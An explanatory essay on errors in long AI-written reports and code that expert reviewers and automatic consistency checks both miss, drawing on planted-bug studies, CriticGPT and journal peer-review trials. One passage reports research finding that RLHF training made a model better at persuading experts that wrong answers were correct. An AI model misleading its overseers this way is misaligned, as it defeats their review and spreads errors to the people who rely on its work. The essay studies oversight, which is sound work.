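# Errors in long technical outputs that both expert reviewers and consistency checks miss

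## What reviewers and consistency checks are asked to catch

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, now write long technical documents such as research reports, financial analyses, and whole programs with explanatory text. Most of what they write is correct, but the errors appear in the same confident prose, with nothing to mark them. People who rely on these documents have two main safeguards, expert review and automatic checks. An automatic check can compare several outputs of the same model, compare the parts of one output with each other, or have the model rate its confidence in each statement. Expert time is scarce, so organisations often use the automatic check to choose what the expert reads. Both safeguards miss errors, and how much the automatic check adds depends on which errors it misses.

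### One report, six errors

Suppose a water company asks a model whether to service its pumps more often. The model writes a script to analyse two years of sensor records, runs it, and writes a 3,000-word report on the results. The company receives the report, the script, the log of the run and a data file. The report contains about 150 checkable claims, and six of them are wrong.

The density of claims is realistic. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write memos of 900 to 1,200 words plus a short table of metrics. They extracted an average of 48 to 63 claims per memo, depending on the system, counting reported values, comparisons, computed changes, statements about causes and plain descriptions. Six wrong claims in 150 is an error rate of 4 percent, which is higher than the 1 to 2 percent of claims in those memos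 that official filings contradicted, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

Even when each claim is unlikely to be wrong, a long document can be likely to contain an error, which matters to someone who has to act on all of it. If each of 150 claims had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong claim would be 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78 percent. Luo and colleagues give the general formula and warn that errors may cluster in particular documents, which would make the actual figure lower.

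The six errors in the pump report cover five types.

| Error type | Claim in the report | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The maker's warranty covers the bearings | The warranty excludes them |
| Wrong number | Type A pumps run 412 days between failures | 412 is the log's figure for type B; type A's is 367 |
| Wrong number | A new bearing costs €140 | The price in the data file is €1,400 |
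| Contradiction between parts | The summary puts the number of pumps at 38 | A table in the body lists 41, the correct number |
| Omission | Failures fell by a third in the second year | The sensors were offline for four months of that year, and the report leaves this out |
| Bug spread over many lines | Most failures come the day after a pressure spike | One function reads times as local, another as UTC, and a third matches the records by date |

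The distinction between a wrong number and a wrong fact follows *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research. The truth of a numeric claim depends on a measurable value for a particular thing and period, while that of a descriptive claim depends on a status, condition or relation. A wrong number can be a real result reported for the wrong thing, which *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) calls misattribution. For example, a search of the log for the pump report's "412" will find it, but the result belongs to a different pump.

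An omitted sentence can't be counted as a claim, so the table assigns each omission to the claim it makes misleading. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) created such errors by deleting text from psychology papers, including the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated. To catch these errors, a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. *DeepFact* (2026), which classifies factual errors in AI research reports, includes the similar case of a survey that leaves out known categories or claims to be exhaustive without support.

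The bug in the script is hard to catch for a different reason. Each of the three functions is reasonable on its own, and only a reader who considers all three together will see that failures near midnight are assigned to the wrong day. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) notes that complex bugs in real software can spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and lists this among the cases its experiments did not investigate.

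### How the check decides what the expert sees

In the simplest arrangement, the automatic check scores each of the 150 claims and sends only the most suspicious ones to the expert. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on financial question answering, assumes there are too many answers for people to review, so the system has to send reviewers the ones most likely to be wrong.

Suppose the check flags 21 claims in the pump report. Three are wrong (the 412 days, the bearing price and the number of pumps) and 18 are correct. The expert reviews all 21 and corrects the price and the pump count, but approves the 412 days after finding that figure in the log. Four errors remain in the report. They are the 412 days and three errors that the expert never saw because the check didn't flag them (the warranty, the sensor outage and the time-zone bug).

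The warranty error is especially frustrating because this expert has ordered bearings for these pumps for years and would have spotted it at once if asked to review it. As Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, "An answer below the review cutoff remains exposed." They measure exposure as the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews, which is three out of six in the example.

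A company that produces hundreds of such reports may instead filter whole documents, using a single overall score to decide whether anyone reads each one. If that score is an average, a few errors barely lower it. For example, if the 144 correct claims each score 0.9 for reliability and the six wrong ones each score 0.3, the average is 0.876, only slightly below the 0.9 of a flawless report. The report could then be released with all six errors without anyone having read it.

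Other arrangements place the risk elsewhere. The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built certifies numbers that it can trace to the right experiment and leaves everything else to a person, so the dangerous mistake is to certify a number wrongly. An organisation can also pay the expert to read the full report while the check runs alongside. This check may be a critic, a language model that reads an output and writes down the problems it finds. The critic that McAleese and colleagues built quotes a passage of code and comments on it. Some of their human reviewers started from the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete.

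### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Recall is the share of the errors present that a reviewer or check finds. The check in the example found three of six, a recall of 50 percent. The expert found two of the three errors on the list, or 67 percent, but the company corrects only two of the six, or 33 percent. To interpret a recall figure, readers need to know whether the researchers divided by all the errors in the document or only by those the reviewer had a chance to see.

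The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that a reviewer or check wrongly flags. Here it is 18 of 144, or 12.5 percent. Because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, even this rate gives the expert six false flags for every real error flagged, and a reviewer who sees mostly false flags may start to dismiss flags without checking them. Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that flagged all 150 claims would have perfect recall but be useless.

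Many checks produce a score and let the user choose the cutoff for flagging an item. A stricter cutoff catches more errors but raises more false alarms, which makes two checks with different cutoffs hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct item. For example, six wrong claims and 144 correct ones make 864 pairs of one wrong and one correct claim. If the wrong claim has the more suspicious score in 648 of those pairs, the AUROC is 648/864, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every error above every correct claim gives 1. The AUROC does not show how many claims the expert must read or how many of the flags will be real errors. When errors are rare, a check with a respectable AUROC can still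 flag mostly correct claims.

### What the automatic checks compare

"Consistency" covers two quite different checks.

Sampling consistency is how far several answers from one model to the same prompt agree with each other. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) is based on the idea that if a model has learned a fact, fresh samples should repeat it, whereas invented details should differ from sample to sample. For the pump report, this would mean running the original prompt again, perhaps five times, and checking whether the new reports support each claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for long text, which is to split the answer into sentences or claims, score each against the other samples, and flag those that fall below a threshold. The splitting step, called claim decomposition, produces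 short statements that a person or program can check one at a time. (The scoring formulas come later, with the evidence on long text and code.)

Sampling cannot catch a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that a model gives in every sample. Suppose the model learned the claim about the warranty from an outdated brochure in its training data. It will then repeat the claim in all five new reports, and the claim will pass the check because the reports agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method targets "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They separate these from cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous data.

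An output is internally consistent if its parts agree with each other, such as the summary with the tables, the report with its log, or the script with the description of the method. Checking this doesn't require a second sample. For this check, *TVIR* (2026), which evaluates AI-written reports that mix text and images, instructs the evaluating model to look only for contradictions within the report and to ignore whether its statements are true. Some contradictions are obvious, like 38 pumps in one place and 41 in another. *ReportLogic* (2026) describes a subtler pattern, in which each number looks reasonable in its own context but nobody has reconciled it with the others.

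The comparison can extend to the code. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a report and its program can disagree. A script may print a hand-typed result, define a module that the program never runs, or use made-up data in place of the dataset the report names. A checker can find some of these by reading the code but has to rerun the program to find others, and Shen and colleagues do both. Readers of the report usually do neither, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that people who never see the code or logs often make decisions based on an agent's report.

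Either kind of consistency can hold without the other. Suppose the script converted units incorrectly, and the same wrong total appeared in the log, the data file and the report. Those parts would agree, but fresh samples with newly written scripts would probably give a different total and expose the error. But a fresh sample may also group the pumps differently and get a different but equally correct number, so disagreement between samples is weaker evidence against a computed figure than a mismatch between a report and its own log.

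Per-claim confidence is a score for how likely one statement is to be true. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) represents a long answer as a set of claims c₁ to c_N, each with a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1 and a true label zᵢ that is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A useful pᵢ is high for correct claims and low for wrong ones. The score can come from the model's own words or from the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking a model for its confidence. The model can state a number along with its answer, or a second prompt can present the finished answer and ask how likely it is to be true. The paper treats agreement between samples as a separate signal, and a model can report high confidence in a claim that its own samples contradict.

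### Planted and natural errors

To measure recall, researchers need to know how many errors there were to find. One way is to plant errors, which means putting mistakes into a text or program on purpose. Natural errors are the ones the author or model made unprompted. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers, so a reviewer's recall was the number found out of 100. Planting also gives researchers control over the errors. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used planted errors because natural ones are hard to hold constant across conditions, and limited each altered text to one mistake in a known place.

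False alarms are harder to count this way. Litvak's papers also had uncatalogued flaws, so a comment that matches no planted error might be a false alarm or might identify a real flaw. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has its reviewers read an unaltered copy of each paper as well as the altered ones. This helps, but the unaltered copy may contain errors of its own.

The larger worry about planted errors is that they may be subtler or more obvious than real ones. McAleese and colleagues asked the people who planted their bugs to verify that a critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, which favours subtle bugs. Automatic planting often flips a single comparison or swaps one operator. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, a test of reviewers of hardware code, suggests that such a change may stand out more than a mistake in plausible-looking code generated by a model. *BugPilot*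 (2025) tries to produce more realistic bugs by asking a coding agent to add a feature and keeping the bugs it introduces by accident. Even if the individual errors are realistic, the mix is still artificial. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over the categories, and nobody knows how common each category is in real papers.

Natural errors avoid that problem but create a worse one, because they are recorded only if a person or a test has found them. The natural bugs used by McAleese and colleagues were ones that a human rater had already noticed. Mahmud confirmed the faults in the hardware code by simulation, so the labels did not depend on a reviewer noticing them, but a simulation can reveal only the faults that its test cases trigger.

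In the pump example, suppose the company eventually discovers four of the six errors, but the sensor outage and the time-zone bug stay hidden. An auditor using the company's records would calculate that the automatic check caught three of four errors, a recall of 75 percent, when it actually caught three of six, or 50 percent. The two missing errors are also the ones that matter most for judging the safeguards together. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) recommends reporting detection rates for planted and real errors side by side. This is sensible, but it still leaves out the real errors that nobody found.

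### Do the two safeguards miss the same errors?

Suppose the same expert now reads the whole pump report, and the check runs separately. The expert finds the price, the pump count and the warranty. The check again finds the price, the pump count and the 412 days. Each finds three of the six errors, a recall of 50 percent, and together they find four. The sensor outage and the time-zone bug are joint misses, errors that neither the human reviewer nor the automatic check flags.

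The same two recall figures could have come with very different outcomes. If the expert had found exactly the three errors that the check missed, the report would have gone out with no errors. If both had found the same three, the second safeguard would have added nothing. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth from separate recall figures, however precise they are. We need evidence on whether experts and checks miss the same errors.

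## Planted bugs in code: what human reviewers missed

To tell whether experts and automatic checks miss the same errors, we first need to know how much experts miss on their own. For code, we can start with a 2024 experiment by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a contractor gives a high rating to code with a hidden bug, the training rewards the bug. The researchers therefore built a critic, CriticGPT, to help contractors notice more bugs, and compared its reviews with reviews that contractors wrote without help.

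### How the contractors planted bugs

The code came from ChatGPT's training pipeline. The researchers kept responses in which at least half the lines were Python and took only the largest block of code from each. A contractor then edited the code to introduce a subtle bug and described the bug as if reporting it in a code review.

In one example from the paper, the original function correctly makes a list of n separate empty lists. The contractor replaced this with a shorter expression that repeats a single empty list n times. The result looks the same when printed, but all n entries are the same list, so changing one changes them all. The code doesn't crash, and a quick test would probably pass.

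The contractors ran a critic on the altered code as they worked, and if it caught the bug in all three attempts, they tried a subtler one. This filter is fairly mild, since a bug passes if the critic misses it even once. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches 90 percent of the time would pass 27 percent of the time, and one that it catches half the time would pass about 88 percent of the time. The researchers didn't enforce the rule strictly, but they found that it still made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and the research team.

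### What the reviewers missed, and why

The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. They could run the code, consult reference manuals, and decline tasks. They declined only 4 percent of tasks, mostly because they were broken or not in English.

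Other contractors scored the reviews by comparing four critiques of the same code, none of them their own, without knowing who or what had written them. They saw the description of the planted bug and rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique had pointed it out. A reviewer who noticed the bug but didn't write it down would therefore count as having missed it.

CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT that the researchers prompted to write critiques both caught far more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The paper shows the share each caught in a bar chart but doesn't state the percentages. CriticGPT had trained mostly on code with planted bugs and might have learned the contractors' habits. Ordinary ChatGPT hadn't had that training, so the training alone can't explain the critics' advantage.

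McAleese and colleagues looked through the human critiques and offer three explanations, which they rank by importance:

1. The reviewers wrote short reviews. Without a critic's help, they made fewer comments, despite the 50 minutes.
2. They sometimes lacked domain knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.
3. Some of the bugs were simply hard to find.

This ranking is the researchers' judgement, not a measured breakdown. If it is right, the main problem was that reviewers stopped too early. In the study, critiques that made more claims were also more likely to catch a given bug, so a reviewer who stops after two problems will tend to have low recall, however skilled they are. Asking reviewers for more comments might help, but it would also produce more false alarms.

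The second explanation limits how far the result applies to experts. The contractors knew Python but weren't specialists in the programs' subjects. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform the models, and claim only that their reviewers represent the contractors OpenAI used. An engineer who knows pumps may do better than these contractors at reviewing a script about them.

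### Were the planted bugs too hard?

The filter made the comparison between people and critics more convincing. It removed bugs that a critic caught every time, but no similar filter removed bugs that people found easy. The critics outperformed the reviewers despite this disadvantage, though it was smaller for the final CriticGPT because the contractors had often tested their bugs against ordinary ChatGPT or an early version of CriticGPT. But the filter also left bugs that were subtler than usual, so the reviewers' recall is a poor guide to how they would do on a typical bug.

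The researchers ran a second comparison on the natural errors that contractors had already noticed in ChatGPT's programs. These errors were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to find.

Reviewers' recall would therefore look too low on the planted bugs and too high on the natural ones. The true figure may not lie between the two, because neither set includes natural errors that no contractor noticed, and some of those may be harder to find than any bug a contractor planted.

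Training on human ratings rewards a model for whatever people approve of, including errors they fail to notice. Bugs that a contractor plants by hand have not been selected for going unnoticed in this way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the effect of this training on programming problems and questions about long texts, where the researchers could automatically determine which answers were correct. Experts judged answers from a model before and after RLHF, and the researchers measured how often the experts approved a wrong answer. They concluded that the training made the model better at convincing people it was right when it was wrong.

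On the natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 63 percent of comparisons, against more than 80 percent on the planted bugs. Neither figure is a recall. Contractors were choosing the better critique overall, taking into account accuracy, completeness and concision, so a critic could win 63 percent of the time without finding many more errors. Contractors also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, and agreed more when they had a description of a known bug to judge against. (The 63 percent also appears in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's own summary, but there it refers to a comparison with ordinary ChatGPT's critiques. The paper reports both comparisons, and the results happen to be almost identical.)

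### The bugs that critics invent

The critics' higher recall came with more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues distinguish nitpicks, which are real but trivial complaints, from hallucinated bugs, which don't exist. Both critics produced far more of each than the human reviewers. CriticGPT did better than ordinary ChatGPT, but the researchers still describe its rate as quite high. Raters recorded whether a critique contained at least one such comment, so the study doesn't give a false alarm rate.

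The researchers could adjust the balance. For each answer, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

score + m × (number of passages criticised).

The score came from a second model that predicted how highly people would rate the critique, and m was a number the researchers set. A higher m favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but invent more too. With the standard setting, critiques covered four passages on average. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between caught and invented bugs would be best for training.

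OpenAI also tested people working with CriticGPT. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some but seldom added any. Their reviews were more complete than those of unaided contractors, but no more complete than the critiques CriticGPT wrote alone. They did contain fewer invented bugs than those critiques. The contractors mostly filtered CriticGPT's list and did little searching of their own, so they usually missed the bugs it missed. Their filtering was also imperfect, since OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes made rating mistakes after reading about bugs that didn't exist.

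An earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), found similar benefits outside code when it gave people model-written critiques of the texts they were evaluating. According to *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a later collection of flawed solutions for research on oversight, people who saw critiques alongside summaries found about 50 percent more flaws and took little extra time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though people also found more major and critical ones. They improved most at noticing missing content and only modestly at noticing inaccuracies. This is encouraging because a check that scores one claim at a time can't detect omissions, like the sensor outage in the pump report. But the study didn't compare the flaws people reported with a known total, so we don't know how many they missed.

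False alarms turned out to matter a great deal in practice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the automatic reviewer that OpenAI later put to work on its own code. They write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor can read the whole codebase and run programs, and its developers deliberately gave up some recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want it to make only comments for which this quantity is high:

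P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, every comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes through distraction and lost trust. A comment with a 50 percent chance of being correct then saves 30 − 10 − 7.5 = 12.5 minutes on average. One with a 30 percent chance saves 18 − 10 − 10.5 = −2.5 minutes, a net loss, so the reviewer should leave it out, even though three in ten such suspicions would be real bugs.

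An automatic reviewer that follows this rule will miss some bugs by design. That is reasonable, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time, but it makes a review with no comments weak evidence that the code is correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee. Caution explains only part of the low recall. *PROBE* (2026) asked current coding agents to audit whole codebases, and the best configuration found only 20.8 percent of the bugs that maintainers had fixed.

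### Answers that a first reviewer had called flawless

Besides planted bugs, McAleese and colleagues looked for natural errors that a reviewer had already missed. They ran CriticGPT on many ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6 percent of the time.

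The 24 percent applies only to answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the second contractors in the replication had no critic to pick out suspicious answers for them. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding errors. If the critic flagged 400 of 1,000 answers rated flawless, and contractors downgraded 24 percent of those, they would downgrade 96 answers. That is more than the 60 that unaided contractors would downgrade, but less than twice as many. Some contractors may also have lowered a rating because an invented problem persuaded them.

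The 6 percent could mean that few of the flawless answers had serious problems. It could also mean that a second contractor tends to miss what the first one missed, in which case a second human reading adds less than an organisation might expect. The critic's results suggest that the first reading missed at least some serious errors, but we can't tell from them how many the second reading also missed.

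### Where the critics didn't help

In an experiment that McAleese and colleagues report in an appendix, the critics did not significantly help contractors tell correct code from incorrect code. The researchers collected solutions to difficult problems from programming competitions, where a set of tests determines whether each solution is correct. They showed contractors one solution that passed and one that failed, with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and couldn't run the code.

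The model made these errors naturally, and tests identified them without anyone having to notice them first. The researchers also sampled many solutions to each problem to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. This produced wrong solutions that looked right to people, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs either. This is the study's closest evidence to a direct demonstration of errors that both people and critics miss.

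The test was harsh, however, because the researchers used an early critic without the search procedure and sampled only one critique for each solution. Producing the solutions had taken far more computation than checking them, and the researchers suspect that this imbalance explains the failure. A critic given more computation, or a current model, might well have done better.

However, the critics and another automatic check that OpenAI built from a language model often missed different bugs, even though one might expect them to share blind spots. The researchers trained this second model to classify code as tampered or untampered, then looked at the 10 percent of cases in which it was most confidently wrong. The critics still caught the planted bug in about 54 percent of those cases.

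### The code was short

The study's code was short, so the study is sometimes relevant to long outputs only by extension. Answers in the training data averaged 313 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one set and 396 in another, and 95 percent were under 547 and 660 tokens respectively. At around ten tokens per line, the averages are about 30 and 40 lines. McAleese and colleagues also describe the code in their evaluations as typically "quite short", with no programs that span several files.

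The experiment therefore shows that reviewers with 50 minutes and a working Python installation miss bugs in short programs. It didn't test whether recall falls as programs grow. Recall might fall because a reviewer can't spend a minute or more on each of 4,000 lines, but longer programs also give reviewers more context, and their bugs may have more visible effects. The experiment also didn't cover bugs spread over many lines, like the time-zone bug in the pump script.

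### Longer programs, with and without an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used longer code and reported a recall figure. The researchers took six small programs written by people, each in a Java and a Python version, and planted 48 issues in them. The programs ranged from 75 to 528 lines. Only about 14 of the issues were functional defects, such as converting a number to base 8 when the user asked for base 16. The rest included duplicated code, overly long methods, and comments that didn't match the program. The researchers avoided bugs that would crash the program, since a developer would normally fix those before asking for a review.

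Twenty-nine developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they started from scratch. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI to see what people would do with a perfect tool.

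| Starting point | Issues in the supplied review (average) | Issues in the final review (average) | Planted issues found | Different lines commented on across all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 7.7 | 50% (median) | 484 |
| Review by GPT-4 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 50% (median) | 371 |
| Review listing every planted issue | 4.0 | 9.6 | usually 100% | 407 |

Unaided developers found half the planted issues, in programs they could run and that needed no special knowledge. More surprisingly, giving them a GPT-4 review didn't help. The review contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average, so the developers only had to keep those and add what they would have found anyway. If people and GPT-4 had found issues independently, together they would have found about 71 percent (1 − 0.50 × 0.58), but the median for developers with the review was 50 percent.

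This could be because GPT-4 found issues that people would have found anyway, or because the developers stopped searching once they had a list to work from. Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the locations of the comments support it. Developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly stayed on the lines it mentioned. For one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised a total of eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers with GPT-4's list raised three such issues. This shows that the reviewers with the list looked in fewer places, but not that they would have found the planted issues by looking elsewhere, so both explanations may be partly true.

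As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. I think the order of the two reviews may matter as much as the quality of the AI, though this goes a little beyond the evidence.

The study is small, and its result is less precise than the two identical medians make it look. The paper's regression estimates the effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding an issue as almost exactly zero, but the 95 percent interval runs from about half the odds to about double. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

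Longer programs may also have been harder to review. In the regression, developers had the most trouble with the two programs that were longest on average. The odds of finding an issue in the text-processing program, which had 509 lines in Java and 426 in Python, were about an eighth of those in the maze generator, which had 164 and 75. This means an issue with a 50 percent chance of detection in the maze generator would have about a 12 percent chance in the text-processing program. The odds were also lower in the stopwatch program, with 528 and 258 lines, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Six programs are too few to separate the effect of length from that of their other differences, and developers did no worse on a to-do list program of about 200 lines than on the maze generator.

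The developers kept 89 percent of GPT-4's points on average, which suggests that they found most of them valid. But two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3 and gave GPT-4's additional points an average of 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. GPT-4 made the reviews longer, mostly by adding less serious issues. Neither GPT-4's review nor the perfect review saved time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

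### Finding bugs by writing tests

AI assistance had better results when the task was to write tests. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) had students test a system with 38 known defects, 37 of them planted by the researchers. Thirty participants with a language model found 33 of the defects between them. The ten best found 31 (82 percent), while the ten best in a control group without a model found 24 (63 percent). One participant with a model found no defects, compared with seven in the control group.

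The results may differ from those of the code-review experiment because the AI produced tests instead of comments. Comments direct attention to particular lines, whereas a test runs the program and can fail for reasons nobody anticipated. But the two studies differ in too many other ways, including their participants and models, to be sure of this. Students could also withhold their results after doing badly, which could distort the comparison. The researchers ranked participants partly to limit this problem.

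In the experiment, five defects escaped all 30 participants who had a model's help, so adding more people did not bring recall to 100 percent. If each defect had been equally easy to find, that many people would almost certainly have found them all. The 38th defect occurred naturally and was unknown until this experiment exposed it. Earlier studies had used the same planted defects without recording it, so the list of errors can be incomplete even in a system that researchers prepare specifically for counting them.

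### Planted bugs in AI-written code

People wrote most of the code in these later experiments. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) instead studied bugs in model-written code and directly compared planted bugs with natural ones. In an introductory course at the University of Auckland, 917 students wrote prompts asking a model for short C programs. If the code failed the course's hidden tests, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the system asked the same model to introduce a realistic bug and gave the student the first altered version that compiled but failed the tests. In one case, the inner loop of a sorting function started from the wrong position.

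Students didn't know whether a bug was planted or natural, but they responded differently to the two kinds. They more often fixed planted bugs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. With natural bugs, they more often rewrote the prompt to clarify what they wanted. The planted bugs were small faults in nearly correct programs, while many of the natural ones came from a misunderstanding of the task. Reading the code closely may not be enough to find a misunderstanding, because the reviewer has to compare the program with what the user wanted. Experiments that rely on small planted faults could therefore overestimate how well reviewers handle the errors models make on their own.

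The study doesn't measure how many bugs students would have noticed on their own, because the system showed them which tests had failed. People who use AI-written code often get no such warning. In the security study *Beware EviLLM* (2026), people used ChatGPT for programming tasks and then commented on the experience. One participant reported that the copy button had supplied different, insecure code, while others said they had noticed nothing unusual.

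*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals read code more carefully when they are told that a model wrote it. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each file. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels, so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. They also planted faults to make the task realistic.

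Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent where the code was more complex. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to both kinds of code. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. But they chose not to score how many of the planted faults each participant found. Time spent looking is a poor substitute for that count, since the OpenAI reviewers missed bugs even after 50 minutes on a few dozen lines.

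## Planted errors in long documents, and the effect of length

The longest program in those experiments had about 500 lines, and the reviewers were general programmers. Journal peer review is closer to an expert reading a long technical report, because researchers who know the methods read a complete manuscript and write down the problems they find. Some medical journals have measured how well this works by sending reviewers papers with planted errors.

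### What journal reviewers found

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. The 221 people who sent back reports, about half of those approached, commented on an average of two. A few mentioned four or five, and many mentioned none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. Some of the reviewers didn't know they were taking part in a study. The researchers pooled them with a matching group that did know, and the pooled average was 1.9, so there is no sign that reviewers did badly just because the exercise was artificial.

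*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial that the BMJ ran next. The researchers disguised three published reports of clinical trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. They chose trials of everyday matters, such as medical records, that reviewers from any specialty could judge. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, knowing that the papers belonged to a study. They had three weeks for each paper and were not paid. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop on appraising trials, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training.

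The table shows the average number of major errors that each group found, out of nine.

| Group | Paper 1, before training | Paper 2, two to three months after training | Paper 3, about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 2.6 | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | about 2.6 | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-teaching package | about 2.6 | 3.14 | 3.37 |

Reviewers found 29 percent of the planted errors in the first paper. Training helped them find about one more error in the second paper, but by the third the advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

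The reviewers took their time. Untrained reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a paper and trained ones 117, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the trained reviewers probably found more errors because they knew better what to look for.

The untrained group's recall also varied with the document. These reviewers found 24 percent of the nine major errors in the second paper and 30 percent of the nine in the third. Any comparison between long and short documents has to separate the effect of length from differences like this one.

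*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) is a later analysis of the same trial that looked at which errors reviewers missed. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a study assigns patients to treatments. Even so, fewer than 40 percent of reviewers who didn't recommend rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with over 60 percent of those who recommended rejection. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, perhaps because they can't always recognise these from the methods alone.

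Most reviewers reached the right verdict despite low recall. Three-quarters of the untrained group recommended rejecting the second paper, even though they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors on average. A journal may need only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to do so. The trial may therefore understate what the reviewers could have found. A company that wants to correct a report and then act on it needs to know all the errors, and a reviewer used to refereeing for journals may stop too soon.

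### Contradictions in a published trial report

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave readers what looks like an easier task. They asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of one published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that cannot both be true. The errors were not planted, but the researchers had already found 37 through prolonged analysis. The readers found two more.

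Many of the discrepancies could be found with arithmetic alone. In one table, 18.1 percent of 200 patients had a particular lesion, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5 percent of the total. Another table gave the change from a reading of 1,546 to one of 1,539 as −29.3 instead of −7.

Readers missed 95.3 percent of the discrepancies, and 62 percent of them found none at all. Half of the readers were medical students, but the median number found by the others was also zero. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time of 20 minutes found only 11.5 percent. Eighty-two percent of readers missed even the most widely noticed discrepancy. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale that runs from 1 to 4.

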